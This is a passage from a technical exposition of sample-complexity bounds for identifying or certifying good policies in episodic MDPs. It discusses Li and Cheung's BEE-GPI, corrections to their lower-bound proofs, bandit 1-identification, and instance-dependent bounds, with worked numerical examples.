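To certify that no policy in an MDP reaches the threshold, an agent needs to test a transition only if changing its probabilities could make some policy reach it. In the three-state example with μ0 = 1.2, the early policy would reach the threshold if p₁ were 0.6, so the agent needs at least 104 trials of p₁ at δ = 0.05. If it knows the rest of the MDP, it needs no trials of p₂, because the late policy is worth at most 1 whatever p₂ is. A hard negative instance therefore needs many transitions, each of which could make some policy reach the threshold if its probabilities were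 different.

Li and Cheung build an MDP from a binary tree with N levels, plus a good state and a bad state, so the number of states is S = 2^N + 1. Every episode starts at the root. In each state above the lowest level, actions 1 and 2 lead to the two children, and every other action is a gamble. In the lowest level, every action is a gamble. A gamble leads to the good state with probability r, which lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and otherwise to the bad state. The agent then stays in that state until the end of the episode, and the good state gives a reward of 1 at each stage.

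A gamble at stage h leaves H − h stages of reward, so it is worth (H − h)r. The best policy gambles immediately, and V* = (H − 1)r. Suppose μ0 is larger than this, so that None is the correct answer. Now raise the success probability of one gamble at stage h to just above μ0/(H − h). A policy that walks to that state and takes that gamble is now worth more than μ0, and None is wrong. The probability of None must be at least 1 − δ before the change and at most δ after it, so

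E[N_h(s, a)] · kl(r, μ0/(H − h)) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The same inequality holds for every gamble in the tree. Li and Cheung add up the inequalities and conclude that, on this MDP,

E[τ] ≥ c · HSA/g² · log(1/δ)

for some constant c > 0. Two steps in their derivation need correcting. One correction makes the bound stronger, and the other limits the range of g.

The first concerns the last step, which divides the total number of visits by H because every episode has H steps. This division is unnecessary. An episode contains at most one gamble, since the agent can't return to the tree afterwards, so the visits to gambles add up to at most τ. Without the division, the factor H becomes H².

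The other concerns the size of the change. An agent that gambles at stage h has already given up h − 1 stages of possible reward. A hidden good gamble has to make up for this loss as well as for g, so its success probability must rise by

(g + (h − 1)r)/(H − h).

The published proof uses roughly g/H as the required change for every gamble. This is correct at the root, but lower in the tree it is correct only if g is at least comparable to the tree's depth, about log₂S. When g is smaller, the required change there is much larger than g/H and therefore easier to detect.

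For example, when N = 4, A = 4, H = 30 and r = ½, the tree has 15 states, there are 46 gambles, and V* = 14.5. The table gives the minimum expected number of visits to each gamble for δ = 0.05.

| Stage of the gamble | Number of gambles | Visits to each, g = 1 | Visits to each, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 889 | 89,155 |
| 2 | 4 | 367 | 2,307 |
| 3 | 8 | 191 | 637 |
| 4 | 32 | 113 | 278 |

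For g = 1, the total is about 8,378 episodes. Each visit takes its own episode, so dividing the total by H, which gives 279, would be an undercount. When g falls to 0.1, the visits to each root gamble increase a hundredfold, but those at stage 4 increase only about 2.5 times. The total therefore rises to about 201,500, rather than the 837,800 that a 1/g² rate would give.

If g is at least log₂(S − 1), every required change is below 2g/H. Li and Cheung also prove that kl(p, q) ≤ 3(p − q)² for probabilities between ¼ and ¾. As long as the altered probabilities stay in that range, the corrected argument gives

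E[τ] ≥ (S − 2)(A − 2) · H²/(12g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

This has order H²SA log(1/δ)/g², which is H times the published bound. For smaller g, the published order HSA/g² still follows in two cases. If S is at most about H, the root's gambles are enough by themselves. If g is at least about log₂S/√H, the extra factor of H makes up for the larger changes. The proof doesn't establish the bound for a tree with many more states than stages and a very small g.

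### A stronger bound from the waiting-state MDP

Late gambles are worth less in this tree because the good state starts giving reward as soon as the agent arrives. In the waiting-state MDP of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, rewards begin only after the last possible arrival, so every route has the same value.

Li and Cheung write that the lower bounds for ε-optimal identification do not apply to the threshold task. The theorem of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues does not apply, because it covers only algorithms that must come within ε of V*. But their MDPs can still serve as instances of the threshold task, and a short calculation, which is in neither paper, then gives a lower bound with an H³ factor.

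As before, let R be the number of rewarding stages and n the number of triples of stage, leaf and action. In the reference MDP every triple leads to the good state with probability ½, so every policy is worth R/2. Set μ0 = R/2 + g, which makes this a negative instance. Now raise the probability at triple i to just above ½ + g/R. The route through that triple is worth more than μ0, so None becomes wrong. For g ≤ R/4, the change of measure gives

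E[N_i] ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ))/kl(½, ½ + g/R) ≥ R²/(4g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

Each episode passes through exactly one triple, so adding up the n inequalities gives

E[τ] ≥ nR²/(4g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

With H/3 exit stages, at least S/4 leaves and R ≥ H/3, this becomes

E[τ] ≥ H³SA/(432g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ))

for g ≤ H/12, under the same conditions on the size of the tree as before. The 1/g² rate now holds for every triple, however small g is.

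The running example has 160 triples and R = 16. With g = 1, the threshold is 9 and every policy has value 8. At δ = 0.05, each triple needs at least 136 visits, for a total of about 21,700 episodes. Using the exact divergences instead of the simpler bounds raises the total to about 53,800.

Identifying an ε-optimal policy in the same example, with ε = 1, required at least 5,847 episodes at a similar level of approximation. Most of the difference comes from the size of the hidden change. In the identification proof's alternatives, one route is better by 2ε. Here a route only has to be better by slightly more than g, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many visits. A certifying algorithm must also test every triple, because its default answer, None, is wrong in all 160 alternatives, whereas an identification algorithm can leave one triple untested.

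If transitions are stage-independent, the same calculation for the version without a waiting state gives a bound of order H²SA log(1/δ)/g². In the example, the number of triples falls to 16 and R rises to 26, so the bound is about 5,700 episodes.

### How close algorithms come

The algorithm of Li and Cheung maintains an upper confidence bound on V* and answers None once this falls below μ0 at a strict enough confidence level. They prove that its expected number of episodes on a negative instance is at most of order

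(H⁴SA log(1/δ) + H⁴S²A log log(1/δ))/g²,

plus terms that do not grow as δ shrinks. The leading term is H³ times their own lower bound, but only H times the one from the waiting-state MDP.

The remaining factor of H comes from the way their proof adds up errors. Until the algorithm stops, its confidence bounds are at least g apart in a typical episode. Ignoring constants, adding these widths over τ episodes gives

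gτ ≤ H²√(SAτβ),

where β contains log(1/δ) and a term of order S log τ. Solving for τ gives H⁴SAβ/g². The H² appears because the proof allows the value of the next state to vary by up to H at every stage. An analysis based on Dann and Brunskill's variance identity has √(H³) in place of H², which leads to H³SA.

The secondary terms are also large. With the constants in the proof, the algorithm is guaranteed to stop within roughly ten trillion episodes on the 160-triple example at g = 1, and most of that total comes from the terms proportional to H⁴S²A. It may stop much earlier.

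Existing identification algorithms can remove the extra factor of H if the agent runs them repeatedly with smaller and smaller ε. In phase k, set ε = H/2^k and allow an error probability of δ/5^k. Run an ε-optimal identification algorithm, then play the policy it returns until the average reward v is within ε of the policy's true value. There are three cases:

- If v + 2ε is below μ0, answer None. The policy is worth at most v + ε, so V* is at most v + 2ε.
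- If v − ε is at least μ0, return the policy.
- Otherwise, go on to the next phase.

The error probabilities add up to δ/4, so the procedure is δ-PAC. On a negative instance, v is at most V* + ε, so v + 2ε is at most μ0 − g + 3ε. The procedure therefore returns None by the first phase in which ε is below g/3, unless that phase fails. With H = 30 and g = 1, this is the seventh phase, where ε ≈ 0.23.

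Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes in a phase, so all the phases together use at most about 4/3 as many episodes as the last one. Unless g is close to H, the last ε is at least g/6, so the total is at most about 48 times the number of episodes in one identification run with ε = g, ignoring logarithmic factors. Failed phases add little to the expected total, because their probability falls by a factor of five per phase while the number of episodes rises by a factor of four.

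The identification step can use the 2023 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues with the repeat-and-test conversion, which needs H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes up to logarithmic factors. The procedure then needs on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/g² episodes to certify None, again up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound from the waiting-state MDP, so for stage-dependent transitions, the worst-case number of episodes for certification has the same form as for best-policy identification, with g in place of ε.

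### Asking only whether a good policy exists

Negative instances are no easier in the worst case if the agent only has to say whether some policy reaches μ0, without naming one. The lower-bound proofs use only the probability that the algorithm answers None, so they apply unchanged to an algorithm that answers yes or no.

Any saving has to come on positive instances. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, study a related question for one-step decisions, such as whom to treat, using a fixed dataset. They call a policy improving if it does better than giving everyone the same treatment. Finding an improving policy also proves that one exists, so deciding existence never takes more data than finding one. They prove that it takes substantially less under a monotonicity condition on the algorithms that search for improving policies. Their algorithms may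 abstain when the data are insufficient, whereas a δ-PAC algorithm for good-policy identification must keep playing episodes on a negative instance until it can justify answering None.

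## Why can finding a good enough policy be cheaper than ruling one out?

A single policy with value at least μ0 is enough to prove that an instance is positive. To answer None, an algorithm has to rule out every policy. It must check every place where a better transition could exist, and the number of episodes needed for each check includes a factor of log(1/δ).

In the 160-triple example with μ0 = 9, suppose one triple leads to the good state with probability 0.625 and the rest with probability 0.5. The route through the good triple is worth 10 and the others are worth 8, so the algorithm has to return the good route. If the probability at that triple were just under 0.5625, the right answer would be None. By the change-of-measure argument, the algorithm therefore needs at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/kl(0.625, 0.5625) visits to the triple, which is about 264 at δ = 0.05. Each tenfold reduction in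 δ adds about 286 visits. If all 160 triples have probability 0.5, the answer is None, and each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 46,800 episodes, because the algorithm needs the extra confidence about every triple.

On a positive instance the agent still has to search for the good triple, but the search doesn't have to be reliable. If it produces a bad route, the agent can detect this by playing the route repeatedly, then resume searching. A bad route therefore uses up episodes but rarely leads to a wrong answer. Only the verification needs confidence 1 − δ, and it tests one policy, however many states and actions there are. In this section, g = V* − μ0 is the margin by which the best policy exceeds the threshold.

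### Finding one good arm

Researchers first worked out this split between search and verification for bandits. Suppose there are 100 arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If all the arms have mean 0.4, certifying None takes at least 20,000 × ln(1/(2.4δ)) pulls. If one arm has mean 0.6, verifying that its mean is above the threshold takes only about 200 × ln(1/δ) pulls when δ is small.

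Degenne and Koolen prove that 2/(μ₁ − μ0)² is the best possible coefficient of log(1/δ) as δ goes to zero, where μ₁ is the mean of the best arm. The other arms do not affect it, even if some also exceed the threshold. Their algorithm, Sticky Track-and-Stop, attains this coefficient. When two arms are equally good, verifying either one is enough, so an agent that divides its pulls evenly between them takes twice as long as one that picks an arm and stays with it. An algorithm that always follows the arm that currently looks best may keep switching. To make theirs stick to one arm, Degenne and Koolen fix an order of the possible answers in advance and have the algorithm work on the first one that is still plausible.

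A limit as δ goes to zero doesn't measure the number of pulls the search takes, because that number becomes negligible next to log(1/δ). For a fixed δ, the search can take most of the pulls. According to Li and Cheung, the analysis of Sticky Track-and-Stop by Poiani and colleagues (2025) has a term at least as large as K²/(μ₁ − μ₀)⁴ for K arms, which is 100 million pulls in this example.

If many arms are good, the agent doesn't need to try all of them. When m of K arms exceed the threshold, a random sample of about K/m arms will probably include a good one. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson use this idea in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019), whose algorithm runs on random subsets of different sizes, called brackets. But their bound depends on the good arm closest to the threshold, so one barely acceptable arm can make it much larger.

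Li and Cheung took a different approach in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025), with an algorithm that alternates between a low-confidence search and a high-confidence check. Its guarantee is nearly optimal when exactly one arm is good. In 2026 they combined it with brackets to cover any number of good arms. Number the arms from best to worst, and let Δⱼ be the distance of arm j from the threshold. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of pulls is the smallest value, over the good arms j, of

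log(1/δ)/Δⱼ² + (1/j) · Σₐ 1/max{(μⱼ − μₐ)², (μₐ − μ0)²}.

The first term is the number of samples needed to verify arm j. The second is the number needed to find an arm at least that good, and it includes the factor 1/j because any of the top j arms will do.

Suppose one arm has mean 0.9, 49 have mean 0.6 and 50 have mean 0.4, with the threshold still at 0.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

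| Target | Search | Total at δ = 0.05 | Total at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm at 0.9 | 751 | 769 | 837 |
| Any good arm | 123 | 423 | 1,505 |

At moderate confidence it is better to settle for one of the common arms at 0.6 than to search for the rare arm at 0.9. This reverses at high confidence, because the rare arm is much quicker to verify. The two targets take the same number of episodes at δ ≈ 0.001.

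The agent doesn't know which target is better, so the 2026 algorithm runs copies of the search on nested random brackets of 1, 2, 4 and more arms, giving each copy one pull in turn. With 100 arms there are eight copies, and the total number of pulls is at most eight times what the fastest copy needs. Only the copy that includes every arm may answer None. The matching lower bound holds for the worst ordering of the arms and requires δ below 10⁻⁸. The ignored logarithms include a factor of log⁵K in the upper bound's search term, which is about 2,000 for 100 arms.

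### A lower bound for positive MDPs

For MDPs, Li and Cheung prove a lower bound with the same two parts, using what they call a uniform instance. It has S − 2 ordinary states, a good state and a bad state. At every odd stage the agent is in an ordinary state drawn uniformly at random, whatever it did before. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability r + ε, and every other action leads there with probability r. The good state gives a reward of 1. An episode therefore gives the agent H/2 separate chances at this reward, and V* = H(r + ε)/2.

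On this instance as labeled, the search can be free. An algorithm could start by verifying the policy that always takes action 1, and fall back on a general method if that fails. It would be correct on every MDP and very fast on this one. Li and Cheung therefore consider every way of relabeling the actions, separately for each state and stage, and bound the expected number of episodes on the worst relabeling:

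E[τ] ≥ c · (H log(1/δ)/g² + H²SA/g²)

for some constant c > 0. To prove it, they let the algorithm shuffle the action labels at random before it starts. Shuffling keeps it δ-PAC, and its expected number of episodes becomes the average over all relabelings, which is at most the worst case. It is then enough to prove the bound for algorithms that treat all labels alike.

For the verification term, the alternative MDP lowers the success probability of the best action everywhere, until V* is just below μ0 and None is correct. The change in each probability is about 2g/H, so the divergence per gamble is at most 12g²/H². Each episode has H/2 gambles, so

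E[τ] ≥ H/(6g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The search term is on the order of SA/ε² episodes because the algorithm must try each inferior action a number of times proportional to 1/ε², at a constant fraction of the states and stages. Suppose instead that it often returned the best action at some state and stage after very few trials of that action and of another action, *a*. It could hardly distinguish the two with so little data, so it would also return *a* with probability at least 1/100. The same would be true of every other inferior action, since the algorithm treats labels alike. With more than 100 actions, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

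Li and Cheung require the threshold μ0 to be at most three quarters of the way from Hr/2, the value of always choosing wrongly, to V*. This makes g at least Hε/8, so SA/ε² becomes H²SA/g² up to a constant. Their theorem allows any μ0 above Hr/2 within this limit, but the proof of the search term needs μ0 to be at least halfway from Hr/2 to V*, so that a qualifying policy must choose correctly in at least half of the places.

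Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose there are 100 actions and μ0 is only 5% of the way to V*. An agent could try only ten actions in each place. The best action would be among the ten in about a tenth of the places, which is enough to reach the threshold, and the search would take roughly a tenth as many episodes.

The constant in the search term is very small. With S = 102, A = 101 and ε = 0.002, the published proof gives a lower bound of only about 781 episodes.

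### How BEE-GPI alternates between search and verification

Li and Cheung's algorithm, BEE-GPI (Balanced Exploration-Exploitation for Good Policy Identification), works in phases. Each phase begins with a search, which keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on policy values and always plays the policy with the highest upper bound. In phase k, these bounds may fail with probability 1/3^k, whatever δ is. The search ends in one of three ways:

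- The lower bound for the current policy is far enough above μ0, and this policy becomes the candidate.
- The upper bound on V* is below μ0. The algorithm answers None if 1/3^k is less than δ/10, and otherwise goes on to the next phase.
- The phase uses up its budget of episodes, and the next phase begins with a larger one.

If there is a candidate policy, the algorithm plays it in fresh episodes and returns it once a lower confidence bound on its value, now at a level set by δ, reaches μ0. If the bound doesn't reach μ0 within a second budget, the algorithm resumes the search with all its earlier search data.

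The budgets roughly double from phase to phase, while the probability of a failed search falls by a factor of three. The expected cost of failed searches is therefore a convergent sum that does not involve δ. On a positive instance with margin g, Li and Cheung prove that E[τ] is at most of order

H² log(1/δ)/g² + (H⁴SA log(SAH/g²) + H⁴S²A log(HSA))/g².

The coefficient of log(1/δ) contains neither S nor A, unlike the one in the algorithm's guarantee for negative instances.

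The search should not stop at the first policy that seems to reach μ0, because a policy that exceeds this threshold by only 0.001 takes a million times as many episodes to verify as one that exceeds it by 1. When the confidence bounds hold, BEE-GPI's stopping rule ensures that the candidate's margin is at least (C − 1)/C times the best possible margin, g. C is 1.01, so the guaranteed margin is only g/101, and the proof's bound on the number of verification episodes contains a factor of 101² = 10,201. With C = 2 that factor would be 4, but the bound on the number of search episodes would be about four times larger. For very small δ, a larger C would give a better guarantee.

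### When one coin flip decides the episode

BEE-GPI's verification term is H times larger than the one in the lower bound. A short calculation, which is not in Li and Cheung's paper, shows that H² is the right power in the worst case.

Consider an MDP where every action in the start state leads to the good state with probability ½ and otherwise to the bad state. The agent then stays there, and the good state pays 1 at each of the remaining H − 1 stages. Every policy is worth (H − 1)/2. Set μ0 = (H − 1)/2 − g, so that every policy qualifies and there is nothing to search for. In the alternative MDP, all the actions lead to the good state with probability just under ½ − g/(H − 1), and None is correct. Each episode gives one flip of this coin. For g ≤ (H − 1)/4, the earlier bound on kl for nearly fair coins gives

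E[τ] ≥ (H − 1)²/(4g²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

For H = 30, g = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 446 episodes, compared with about 11 from the corresponding formula for the uniform instance. As with the two coin-tossing policies in the discussion of the horizon, the difference comes from the variance of the total reward. The total here depends on a single flip worth 29, whereas in the uniform instance it is the sum of 15 independent flips worth 1 each.

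BEE-GPI's verification step cannot benefit from the smaller variance because its confidence interval uses only the fact that the total reward lies between 0 and H. An interval based on the observed variance could reduce H² to about H on the uniform instance.

### The size of the saving

The search term can also be larger than H²SA/g². The following calculations, which are also not in Li and Cheung's paper, use the waiting-state MDP from the start of this section, with one good triple out of n.

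Suppose we stop an algorithm after T episodes. If all the triples had probability 0.5, it would visit each one T/n times on average, and the chance that it had returned any particular route would average at most 1/n. Raising one triple to 0.625 changes that chance by at most the square root of half the divergence (Pinsker's inequality). Averaged over the possible locations of the good triple, the probability of having returned the right route is therefore at most

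1/n + √(kl(0.5, 0.625) · T/(2n)).

With n = 160 and T = 2,000, this is about 46%. So for at least one location, an algorithm with δ = 0.05 has at least about a 49% chance of still running after 2,000 episodes, which means it needs at least 980 episodes on average. In general, the same argument shows that the search needs on the order of H³SA/g² episodes, with no log(1/δ) factor.

Existing algorithms can match this up to logarithmic factors. In every other episode, the agent runs the certification procedure from the previous section with error probability δ/2. In the remaining episodes it works in phases with ε = H/2^k. It looks for an ε-optimal policy with error probability 5^(−k), then verifies that policy on fresh episodes at a confidence level set by δ. It returns whichever answer comes first. On a positive instance, the phases find and verify a good policy soon after ε falls below g/3.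 The expected number of episodes is of order

H³SA/g² + H² log(1/δ)/g²,

up to logarithmic factors that leave the coefficient of log(1/δ) free of S and A.

Certifying None takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/g² episodes in the worst case, so a positive instance can reduce the number of episodes by at most a factor of about log(1/δ). This factor is 3.0 at δ = 0.05 and 20.7 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Because the comparison ignores constants and other logarithms, it shows a clear advantage only when the required confidence is very high.

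The reduction in episodes can be much larger when many policies qualify. In the earlier example with 80 good triples out of 160, half of all routes reach the threshold, so the agent could find a good one with almost no search by verifying randomly chosen routes. BEE-GPI's guarantee does not improve in this case because it depends on V*, not on the number of good policies.

### Experiments on two chains

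Li and Cheung tested BEE-GPI on two MDPs with four states in a row, two actions (left and right) and H = 8. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. The agent starts at the end of the row in one MDP and in the state next to it in the other. They set δ = 0.001, used thresholds of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and ran each setting 20 times.

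Li and Cheung compared BEE-GPI with BPI-UCRL, an algorithm for ε-optimal identification from *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*. They gave BPI-UCRL ε = V* − μ0, which an agent would not normally know, but BEE-GPI still needed fewer episodes at every threshold on both chains. All the thresholds were below V*, so the experiments did not measure how quickly BEE-GPI answers None.

Li and Cheung attribute the result to removing S and A from the coefficient of log(1/δ), but at this size that change can explain only a small part of the result. The confidence bounds in the search depend on ln(2SAH/δₖ) plus a term that grows with the number of visits, where δₖ = 1/3^k in phase k. After 1,000 visits to a state-action pair, this sum is 26.4 in the first phase. It would be 32.2 with δ = 0.001 in place of δₖ, so the lower confidence level saves at most about 18% of the search episodes, and less in later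 phases.

The stopping rule probably matters more. BPI-UCRL continues until its upper and lower bounds are within g of each other, whereas BEE-GPI's search can stop once the lower bound is slightly above μ0. If V* is midway between the two bounds, BEE-GPI can stop when they are almost 2g apart, which takes about a quarter as many episodes. Running both algorithms at much smaller values of δ would help separate the two effects.

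## How much less can an easy MDP cost?

In the tree with 160 triples, an algorithm needs at least 11,324 episodes at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 if every triple leads to the good state with probability ½. If instead one triple always leads there and the other 159 never do, 295 episodes are enough, even though the numbers of states, actions and stages are the same. The algorithm that achieves this plays each route until it first fails, and returns any route that succeeds 136 times in a row. Each bad route fails on its first episode, so the search takes at most 159 + 136 episodes.

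The shortcut is also safe on the other MDPs in the family. A route more than ε below optimal succeeds with probability below 0.9375, so the chance that any of the 160 routes wrongly passes is below 2.5%. If no route passes, the algorithm can switch to a slower general method with an error probability of 2.5%.

No valid lower bound for this MDP can exceed 295 episodes. An instance-dependent bound must therefore depend on the MDP's rewards and transitions as well as its size.

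### The smallest change of rewards

Al-Marjani and colleagues proved the first such bound for episodic MDPs with random transitions. They assume Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and unknown means. Their bound is simplest for exact identification (ε = 0), where the algorithm must return an optimal policy.

Let p^π_h(s, a) be the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at stage h, and let p*_h(s, a) be the same probability for an optimal policy. A policy's value is the sum of the mean rewards weighted by these probabilities. Take any suboptimal policy π with gap Δ(π), and write d for the difference p^π − p*. If we keep the transitions fixed and add u_h(s, a) to each mean reward, π gains Σ d·u relative to the optimal policy. It overtakes the optimal policy when

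Σ d_h(s, a) · u_h(s, a) > Δ(π).

Many changes of rewards achieve this, and the proof looks for the one that is hardest to detect. Let n_h(s, a) be the expected visit count before the algorithm stops. For Gaussian rewards, the divergence between the two histories is Σ n·u²/2, so the problem is to minimize a quadratic function subject to one linear constraint. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ d·u)² ≤ (Σ n·u²) · (Σ d²/n).

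The divergence is therefore at least Δ(π)²/(2 Σ d²/n). The best choice of u is proportional to d/n, so it raises rewards where π goes more often than the optimal policy, lowers them where π goes less often, and changes them most in places the agent has rarely visited.

The algorithm must return an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ before the change and at most δ after it. The divergence must therefore be at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which gives

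1 ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ d²/(n·Δ(π)²).

Now multiply both sides by E[τ]. The ratio ρ = n/E[τ] is the average number of visits per episode, and it is itself the visitation distribution of some policy, possibly a randomized one. The inequality holds for every suboptimal π, so we can take the largest right-hand side. We don't know which ρ the algorithm uses, so we have to allow it the most favorable one. The result is

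E[τ] ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · min over ρ, max over π, of Σ (p^π_h(s, a) − p*_h(s, a))² / (ρ_h(s, a) · Δ(π)²).

### Reading the formula

With one state, one stage and two actions, d is 1 for the worse action and −1 for the better one. The sum is (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂)/Δ², which is smallest when the agent plays each action half the time. The bound becomes

E[τ] ≥ 8 ln(1/(2.4δ))/Δ²,

the same constant as in the earlier two-arm calculation. For Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 it is 32 × 2.12 ≈ 68 episodes.

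In a larger MDP, suppose the agent knows the transitions and explores for K episodes with visitation distribution ρ. It estimates the difference in value between π and the optimal policy by weighting its average observed rewards by d. The variance of this estimate is about Σ d²/(Kρ). To learn which policy is better, the agent needs a standard deviation well below the gap Δ, so K must be several times Σ d²/(ρΔ²).

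We add noise of variance 1 to every reward in the three-state example and allow only one action in the good and bad states. The early policy is optimal, and the late policy has a gap of 0.1. If the agent explores by playing each policy half the time, each place contributes to Σ d²/ρ as follows.

| Stage | Where the two policies differ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One goes, the other waits | 4.00 |
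| 2 | One is in the good or bad state, the other goes from the start | 4.00 |
| 3 | Good state with probability 0.5 or 0.9, otherwise bad | 0.76 |

The total is 8.76, and changing the proportions hardly improves it. Dividing by 0.1² and multiplying by 2 × 2.12 gives a bound of about 3,700 episodes. Stage 3 contributes little because both policies end in the same two states, so one sample of a reward there helps to evaluate both. If they ended in different states, stage 3 would also contribute 4, and the bound would be about 5,100. The agent also has to rule out policies that leave the start state at stage 3 or never leave it, but these have a gap of 1, so ruling them out takes only a few episodes.

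I removed an action from the good and bad states because the theorem requires all optimal policies to have the same visitation distribution. In the original example, both actions in the good state earn the same reward, so policies that differ only there are equally good. An algorithm that must be exactly right for every possible set of rewards could not resolve such a tie in a finite expected number of episodes, for the same reason that good-policy identification fails when V* equals the threshold. Ties in states that no optimal policy reaches don't cause this problem.

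### Deterministic transitions

If each action always leads to the same next state, the bound can be stated more explicitly. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, assume that the agent already knows where each action leads, which it could learn in at most SAH episodes, and that only the Gaussian rewards are uncertain. They define the return gap of a state-action pair at stage h as V* minus the value of the best policy that passes through it. Every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm then satisfies

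E[N_h(s, a)] ≥ σ² ln(1/(4δ)) / (4 · max(return gap, ε)²),

where σ² is the variance of each reward. There is one exception. If all the ε-optimal policies pass through a single pair at some stage, the smallest positive return gap at that stage replaces that pair's own gap whenever it is larger.

A tree with two actions and three stages has eight routes. Suppose σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If all the routes are equally good, each of the eight pairs at the last stage needs at least 40 visits, which takes about 322 episodes in total. If one route is better than the others by 1, the lower bound falls to 0.4 visits per pair and 3.2 episodes in total. The ratio of 100 is more informative than either total because the constants in this theorem are small. For two actions with a gap of 0.5, the theorem also gives 3.2 episodes, while the formula above gives 68.

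The value gap of an action in a state is the loss from taking that action and playing optimally afterwards. The return gap is never smaller than this. Suppose a first step loses 5 units of reward and leads to a state where two actions differ by only 0.001. The worse action has a value gap of 0.001, so it would add a term of one million to a sum of inverse squared value gaps. Its return gap is 5.001, which gives a term of about 0.04. The term can be this small because an agent that knows the first step is a mistake doesn't need to find the best action after it.

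The lower bound on episodes is the smallest number of routes through the MDP that together make all the required visits, which graph theory calls a minimum flow. Each episode visits one state-action pair at every stage, so the bound is at least the largest sum of required visits at any single stage and at most the sum over all stages.

For example, suppose the left branch of an MDP offers five actions at stage 2 and one at stage 3, while the right branch offers one at stage 2 and five at stage 3. All routes are equally good, so with the values of σ², ε and δ above, the agent must visit each state-action pair about 40 times. An episode can include at most one of the ten actions in the two groups of five, so the agent needs about 402 episodes. There are two pairs at stage 1 and six at each of stages 2 and 3. The required visits therefore add up to at most 241 at any single stage, and to 563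 over all 14 pairs.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound of order H²SA log(1/δ)/ε² for deterministic MDPs. The H² factor becomes H³ when transitions are random and stage-dependent. The smaller factor for deterministic MDPs is consistent with the total reward having less variance when only the rewards are random.

### When several policies are acceptable

For ε above 0, the algorithm may return any policy within ε of optimal. Let π̂ be one of these acceptable policies. To make it a wrong answer, a change of rewards must let some other policy π lead it by more than ε. At present π̂ leads π by Δ(π) − Δ(π̂), so the required change is Δ(π) − Δ(π̂) + ε. As δ goes to zero, Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that E[τ]/ln(1/δ) is at least

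2 · min over π̂, min over ρ, max over π, of Σ (p^π − p^π̂)² / (ρ · (Δ(π) − Δ(π̂) + ε)²).

The extra minimum over π̂ is there because the algorithm can choose which acceptable policy to certify. With two arms 0.5 apart and ε = 0.6, both arms are acceptable. Certifying the better arm requires excluding a change of 1.1, which gives a coefficient of 8/1.1² ≈ 6.6. Certifying the worse arm requires excluding a change of only 0.1, which gives a coefficient of 8/0.1² = 800.

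In an MDP, a suboptimal policy can take fewer episodes to certify than the optimal one. Suppose the agent can go left, to a state with one action, or right, to a state with ten actions. The ten routes on the right are equally good, and the left route is better by 0.05ε. Optimizing the exploration for each answer gives a coefficient of about 40.6/ε² for the left route and 38.6/ε² for a route on the right. The coefficient is lower on the right because any two routes there share their first step, so the reward for that step cancels when the agent compares them, whereas the left route shares no step with its competitors.

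Having several correct answers also restricts this theorem to the limit of small δ. In exact identification, the algorithm returns the reference MDP's one correct policy with probability at least 1 − δ on that MDP and at most δ on the alternative. With two acceptable policies, an algorithm might return each half the time. For either policy, the data-processing inequality then gives only kl(0.5, 0.05) = 0.83 at δ = 0.05, compared with kl(0.95, 0.05) = 2.65 when there is one correct answer. With more acceptable policies, this value can be even smaller.

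The proof deals with this by adapting Degenne and Koolen's argument for bandits. Let C be the coefficient in the theorem, and suppose the algorithm stops within (1 − ξ)·C·ln(1/δ) episodes, for some small ξ such as 0.1. For each acceptable policy, there are alternative MDPs where returning it is an error, so the algorithm returns it there with probability at most δ. Apart from random fluctuations, this many episodes can make a history more probable on the reference MDP by a factor of only about δ^(−(1−ξ)). So the probability of stopping this early and returning that policy is at most about δ^ξ on the reference MDP, or δ^(ξ/2) with an allowance for the fluctuations.

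The sum of these probabilities over all acceptable policies goes to zero with δ, but at ordinary confidence levels it can be far above 1. The original three-state example has 512 deterministic policies. If all were acceptable and ξ were 0.1, 512·δ^0.05 would fall below 1 only for δ below about 10⁻⁵⁴. This proof therefore gives no useful guarantee at δ = 0.05, though a sharper one might do much better.

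### The cost of learning where actions lead

All the alternatives so far change only the rewards, which makes the minimization easy to solve but leaves out any episodes the agent needs to learn the transitions. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues use a small MDP to show that this omission can be arbitrarily large.

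Their MDP has two stages. In the start state, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to

- a neutral state with probability 1 − 3ε;
- state X with probability 2ε;
- state Y with probability ε.

In the start state, action 2 always leads to X and action 3 always leads to Y. At stage 2, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in X and action 2 gives a reward of 1 in Y. All other rewards are 0.

The algorithm must choose between two candidate policies, both of which play action 1 in the start state. At stage 2, the first policy plays action 1 in both X and Y and has value 1 + 2ε. The second plays action 2 in both and has value 1 + ε. Choosing the second policy counts as an error, because a gap of exactly ε counts as one here, as it did in the bounds of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues.

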